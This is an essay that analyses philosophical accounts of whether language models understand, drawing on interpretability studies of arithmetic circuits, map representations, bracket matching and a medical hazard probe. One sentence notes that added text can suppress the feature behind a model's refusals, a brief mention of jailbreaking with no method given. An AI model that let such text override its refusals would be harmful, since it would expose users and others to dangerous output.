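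They compare a model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel reads the notes that earlier panels left on a large table, adds its own and goes home. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides and no juror grasps the whole case, but on the last day the jury has to give one verdict. Each panel corresponds to a layer, one stage of the model's computation. The table corresponds to a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and the verdict corresponds to the next token.

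### Sound circuitry

On this account, a model understands what it is doing when its output comes from "sound circuitry". The idea builds on earlier work by Beckmann and Queloz, who look for understanding in features, the connections between them, and circuits. A model may have one feature for Michael Jordan and another for basketball, and a connection between the two lets it complete "Michael Jordan plays". A circuit is less tied to particular facts because its procedure works for many contents.

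Circuitry is sound for a given task and range of cases to the extent that its internal states correspond to the things that matter for the task and to how those things depend on one another. This correspondence must not be accidental, and the circuitry must use it in a way that would reliably give correct answers if nothing overrode the circuitry. Researchers also need independent grounds for saying what the states stand for.

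Llama-3.1-8B, for example, uses the same circuit for sums and months. To find the month eight months after June, the model turns June into 6 and adds 8 to get 14. It represents numbers as positions on several circles at once, much as a clock face represents hours. On a circle with five positions, 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but a circle with twenty positions separates them. The model needs several circles together to identify the answer. A later step subtracts 12 to get 2, which is February. For the same reason, Queloz and Beckmann think it would be a mistake to deny that Claude understands addition just because one of its two pathways only estimates the answer.

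A model also does not have to use the same circuitry every time. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study in which researchers searched GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for a set of connections that could perform a task with all the others switched off. In twenty searches, they found several such sets, which had little in common. So when one sound circuit is inactive, the model may be using another.

A model understands what it is doing in a given case only if it has the sound circuitry, the case activates that circuitry, the model applies it correctly, and the circuitry controls the output. Similarly, an expert juror can affect the verdict only if she is on the jury, speaks up, has the facts of the case right and wins the vote.

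Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Understanding is deeper when the model's circuitry is more accurate and general. It has a firmer hold when the model applies that circuitry correctly more reliably, and when the circuitry more reliably controls the output. For example, a student who thinks that every fourth year is a leap year, and always applies this rule, has a shallow understanding with a firm hold. Another student knows that 1900 was not a leap year although 2000 was, and can explain why, but often forgets to check. Her understanding is deeper but has a weaker hold.

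Both students will make mistakes, and Queloz and Beckmann argue that the two problems can be told apart only by inspecting a model's internal workings. That claim seems too strong for simple subjects. The first student makes mistakes only on years such as 1900 and 2100, while the second makes them unpredictably, so a long enough test would distinguish them.

Queloz and Beckmann's definition excludes an accidental match between a circuit and its subject, but not one between a circuit that adds and a circuit that explains adding, which was the problem with the machine in two parts. They accept this and think that understanding shown in one ability need not extend to another. In their view, GPT-4o's failure to write the rhymes it had correctly explained may be a case of polyphonic understanding rather than an illusion of understanding, since the model could still tell that its own words did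 not rhyme.

### Failures that hide competence

If a model can contain sound circuitry and still fail, a failure is weak evidence that it doesn't understand. The simplest explanation may be that the circuitry stayed inactive. For instance, Llama-3 has many rough methods for arithmetic, each of which responds only to a limited range of numbers. People can also switch circuitry off on purpose. Adding certain text to a dangerous request can suppress the feature that normally leads a model to refuse.

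Circuitry can also be active but misapplied. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a small model on taxi journeys in Manhattan until it could predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly all its turns were legal, but some implied impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. The model also did much worse when the researchers made it turn away from its destination three-quarters of the time. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the city's street map.

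According to Queloz and Beckmann, a forthcoming study they conducted with Freitas found an accurate map of Manhattan inside this model. But on detours and unusually long journeys, the model sometimes recorded its position on the map too weakly, errors built up, and the wrong junction could become active. If this is right, the model resembles a driver who knows the city well but has lost track of which corner she is on. Other researchers have not yet checked the finding, and an accurate map matters only if the model uses it to choose its turns.

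A circuit that works correctly can also fail to determine a model's answer. Two groups of researchers found a circuit that tests whether a conclusion follows from the form of an argument, but other mechanisms, which respond to how believable the statements are, can override it. Models are therefore less likely to accept the argument "all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid one about apples and fruit. People show a similar tendency, which psychologists call belief bias, and we don't usually conclude that they have no grasp of logic.

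The clearest evidence of hidden competence comes from bracket matching. Models sometimes close the wrong number of brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweigh reliable ones. When Daking Rai and colleagues amplified the reliable mechanisms, accuracy in some cases rose from about zero to nearly 100%. Amplifying a mechanism doesn't teach a model anything new, so the models must already have had the ability.

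Finally, a model may have an ability but not enough computation to use it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experimental model that can process a problem repeatedly before it answers, without writing out any steps. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The same model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of computation but "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more rounds.

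These cases show that a model can fail at a task and still have most of what it needs to succeed. They are weaker evidence about integration, because in each case the hidden ability and the failed performance belong to the same task. An accurate map would help explain how the taxi model usually drives well. But it wouldn't show that a second model understood Manhattan if that model drove well and explained its routes through separate abilities.

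### Reading hazards from a model's internal states

A medical study seems to reveal an even larger hidden competence. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed action. Doctors had judged 144 of them hazardous and 256 harmless. The model detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) in its replies. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to tell the two groups apart. It scored 98.2% on a measure called AUROC.

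AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hazardous case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 possible pairs, so a score of 98.2% means the probe ranks about 36,200 of them correctly.

Basu and colleagues subtract the model's detection rate from the probe's AUROC and report a gap of 53 points between what the model knows and what it does. But AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks cases, while a detection rate also depends on the threshold for flagging them. A nurse who ranked all 400 patients perfectly by urgency but telephoned only the top 65 would have an AUROC of 100% and a detection rate of 45.1%. It is fairer to compare the share of all cases classified correctly, which was 96% for the probe and about 70% for the model's replies.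 The replies correctly flagged 65 cases and correctly passed 216 harmless ones, and (65 + 216) ÷ 400 ≈ 70%.

Some of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers scored the replies. A program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor", so it missed replies that recommended contacting the patient's healthcare provider. A better search raised the detection rate to 72.9%.

The probe's success may also partly reflect how the researchers assembled the cases. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A classifier that detected only whether the doctor had written a case, and labelled all the doctor's cases hazardous, would have been right about 132 + 188 = 320 of the 400 cases, or 80%. The probe already had an AUROC of 96% at the model's earliest layer, so it may have been responding largely to the wording.

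The researchers had little success in making the model act on this information. Their most effective method corrected 19 of the model's 79 misses but disrupted 4 of its 65 correct detections. Another method, which amplified features associated with hazards, changed no replies. With brackets, by contrast, amplification brought out an ability that was clearly the model's own.

The study therefore shows that a model's internal states can contain information that its replies don't use, but not that the model understood the hazards it missed. On Queloz and Beckmann's own account, the model would fail the requirement that sound circuitry control the output, even if it had such circuitry.

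### Fractured understanding and human standards

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) also allows a system to understand without integrated abilities. On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of a subject if it contains an adequate internal model of the subject, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model to the subject, and the system can use the model to work out the property. Of the two programs that predict how far objects fall, EQUATION could qualify, but LOOK-UP would not, because its table has to grow with every new measurement. Freeborn also rules out success that only an outside investigator can read off, so a probe that researchers train afterwards doesn't count as part of a system's ability.

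Freeborn thinks that neural networks often meet these conditions but that their understanding is "fractured". Their internal variables tend not to match the natural variables of the subject. Their competence also comes from many fragments, each reliable in its own area, rather than from a few general principles. He contrasts this with scientific understanding, in which a few laws cover a wide range of cases.

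Queloz and Beckmann object that "fractured" suggests a unity that the system has lost, and they point out that having many mechanisms can be an advantage. If researchers suppress one of the components that GPT-2 uses to complete a sentence with the right name, others take over. Their point holds for mechanisms that do the same job, since the spare ones make the model more robust. But being able to explain carrying correctly doesn't make a model's arithmetic more reliable if it never uses the explanation to catch a wrong sum.

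Queloz and Beckmann also draw on Millière and Rathkopf's argument that we are too ready to judge models by human patterns. One form of this bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to assume that a model isn't really competent because it solves a problem differently from us. A model that has a general method for addition can add, whether or not people use that method.

Another bias is to assume that failure always shows a lack of competence. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in complicated sentences. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

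Requiring abilities to be integrated could be a bias of this type if the only reason for it were that people's abilities usually go together. But the requirement doesn't say what mechanism should connect them, so a system very unlike us could meet it. People also don't always meet it, since the managers of the sugar factory and the physics students often didn't.

It is harder to tell whether explaining is just an extra demand. Millière and Rathkopf argue that saying whether a sentence is grammatical is not part of tracking its grammar, so a model that fails when asked for a verdict may still be competent. This argument works for grammar because we can say what tracking grammar is without mentioning verdicts. People disagree about whether we can say what understanding is without mentioning explanation. If understanding addition includes being able to use an explanation of it, testing that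 ability doesn't add an irrelevant demand.

### Whom to trust and whom to learn from

We might make progress by asking what we use the concept of understanding for. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, propose that it helps us find people who will remain competent in new situations. We rarely have time to watch a mechanic repair every possible fault before we give him a car, but we can ask him what happens if the thermostat sticks. If he explains that the coolant may stop circulating and the engine may overheat, we expect him to cope with faults we haven't asked about. We also have reason to think he could teach us about engines.

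This suggests an argument against calling an unintegrated system understanding.

1. We call people understanding partly to identify those whose competence extends to new cases.
2. We can seldom observe this competence directly, so we often rely on their explanations.
3. Explanations help us in this way only if they are a guide to what people will do.
4. If nothing connects a system's explanations to its actions, its explanations are not a guide to what it will do.
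5. So if we call the system understanding because of its explanations, we defeat one of the main purposes of the concept.

Queloz and Beckmann do not draw this conclusion. They define understanding as a mental model of a subject's structure that helps one predict and summarise the facts about it. They treat a good explanation as an *indicator* of such a model, and add that the indicators work "at least for human agents". People have to remember, use, demonstrate and teach what they know, which favours knowledge that fits into a few clear principles. Training a system only to predict accurately does not favour such knowledge, so the system may end up with what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate.

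The fourth premise is also too strong as stated, because shared training can make a model's explanations somewhat predictive of what it will do on familiar subjects. But a person's explanation is most useful to us in unfamiliar cases, and in those cases nothing in such a model ensures that its explanations match its behaviour.

A more serious difficulty is that a sign can stop working while the thing it indicated remains, just as a species that never developed fevers could still get infections. If a model's explanations are a poor guide to its competence, we may just need to give it harder problems or look inside it. Queloz and Beckmann can say this because they define understanding as a state distinct from its signs. Someone who thinks understanding includes being able to act on an explanation would not accept it.

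The argument about learning seems to favour unintegrated systems, because a pupil could learn to carry from Claude's explanation no matter how Claude itself adds. But she could also learn it from a textbook, and nobody thinks a textbook understands addition. Besides explaining correctly, a good teacher looks at the pupil's work, notices a missing ten and chooses an explanation that addresses that mistake. To do that, the teacher has to connect what she can explain with the mistakes she can recognise.

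### Limiting the claim to a task

Someone who thinks that unintegrated systems can understand may reply that we should just be more specific. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands a subject "with respect to a task or capacity" and across a stated range of cases. We could then say that a model understands addition with respect to doing sums, and also with respect to explaining them. Nobody would be misled, because neither statement implies the other.

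We already say things like this about people. A retired dancer may understand ballet as a teacher but no longer as a performer, and a patient may trust a surgeon to operate but not to explain the risks. More specific claims would also help a hospital decide what to use a model for. If the model reliably recognises a disease but explains it badly, the hospital could use it to flag cases and ask a doctor to talk to the patients.

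The disadvantage is that we would have to test each ability separately. The mechanic's explanation was useful because it was evidence about repairs we hadn't seen. If a good explanation is evidence only that someone is good at explaining, we lose this shortcut, which is why we have the concept of understanding, according to Queloz and Beckmann's other paper. They regard the loss as unavoidable, since the shortcut is unreliable for language models anyway.

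Limiting *what* a system understands is also different from limiting *the ability* in which it understands it. "She understands addition but not long division" mentions two subjects, and we know what it would mean for her to understand either. "It understands addition for doing sums but not for explaining them" divides one subject by ability, so we still don't know whether the system understands addition. Queloz and Beckmann are not quite consistent about this. They say the range of a claim should cover cases and conditions but not different abilities, yet they later include the spread of competence across abilities when they describe how to assess that range.

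The machine with the teacher inside seems to understand addition for both purposes, yet it can't correct its own sums. Queloz and Beckmann can call this a further ability that the machine lacks. But then whether the machine understands *addition* depends on whether that ability matters, which is what we wanted to know.

Limiting claims to a task is therefore a good way to decide what to trust a system to do, but it replaces the question of whether the system understands a subject with several narrower ones. Queloz and Beckmann make this replacement deliberately, because they think our present concept of understanding is unsuited to language models and want to improve it. Someone may accept their improved concept and still say that, in the ordinary sense, the machine doesn't understand addition.

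### Integration by degrees

The dispute is less sharp if integration comes in degrees. One rough measure would be the share of mistakes in one ability that the agent corrects by using another. Suppose that a pupil makes 20 mistakes in her sums and corrects 15 of them, or 75%, by using her explanation of tens and ones. The machine with the teacher inside would score zero, because the teacher never sees the sums. A pupil who had just begun to learn about place value might score 25%, and it would be arbitrary to say that she understood nothing until she reached some exact percentage.

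A single figure would also hide how integration varies. A pupil might correct most of her mistakes in short sums but none in word problems, or check her work only when a teacher reminds her. We would have to say which abilities influence each other, in which cases and under what conditions, much as Queloz and Beckmann ask for the range of cases in which a circuit controls the output.

On this view, people are not fully integrated either. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of someone who learnt Kepler's laws of planetary motion years ago and now remembers only fragments. She might recall that distant planets take longer to go round the Sun, and that the rule has a square and a cube in it, but not which goes where. She first tries setting the cube of the time in years equal to the square of the distance, measured in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far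 from the Sun as the Earth is, so this gives about 3 years. But she also remembers that Jupiter takes about 12 years, so she swaps the square and the cube. The time is now the square root of 5.2³, or about 11.9 years.

Before she did this, her knowledge of the rule and her knowledge of Jupiter had no effect on each other. She connected them with pencil and paper, perhaps because her daughter had asked about the planets. Queloz and Beckmann think that people often integrate their knowledge this way, by writing it down, teaching it and correcting it when the parts don't fit. If so, integration is often something people achieve when they need it, not a permanent feature of their minds.

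Other people can also make us integrate our abilities. Queloz and Beckmann cite Florian Boge and colleagues, who argue that a scientist's grasp of a phenomenon is often unspoken, and that it counts as properly scientific understanding only when it becomes an explanation other scientists can follow. A scientist who has to answer questions at a conference may find that her explanation doesn't fit what she does in the laboratory, and change one of them.

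Written reasoning may do something similar for language models. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model's chain of thought consists of a few kinds of moves, such as planning, checking and going back. The patterns for these moves were present in the base model before any training in reasoning. The researchers trained a simple classifier to choose the next move and then steered the base model towards it. This removed most of the difference in performance between the two models. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the base model could already make each move but lacked reliable control over when to make it. They call this the orchestration gap.

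Checking is the most relevant of these moves, because it gives a model a chance to correct what it has done using what it can explain. If we count a person's notes as part of how she integrates her knowledge, it seems only fair to count a model's written reasoning too. Freeborn would include such aids as long as they are a stable part of how the system normally works, and not something a user adds when the system goes wrong.

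However, the integration usually lasts longer in a pupil than in a language model. A pupil who keeps finding missing tens in her own sums usually makes fewer of these mistakes over time, and after some months she may no longer need to check, because practice has changed how she adds. A language model can correct itself in the same way during a conversation, but this doesn't change its adjustable numbers. Unless its developers train it further or give it a way to keep notes, it will begin the next conversation just as likely to lose a ten.
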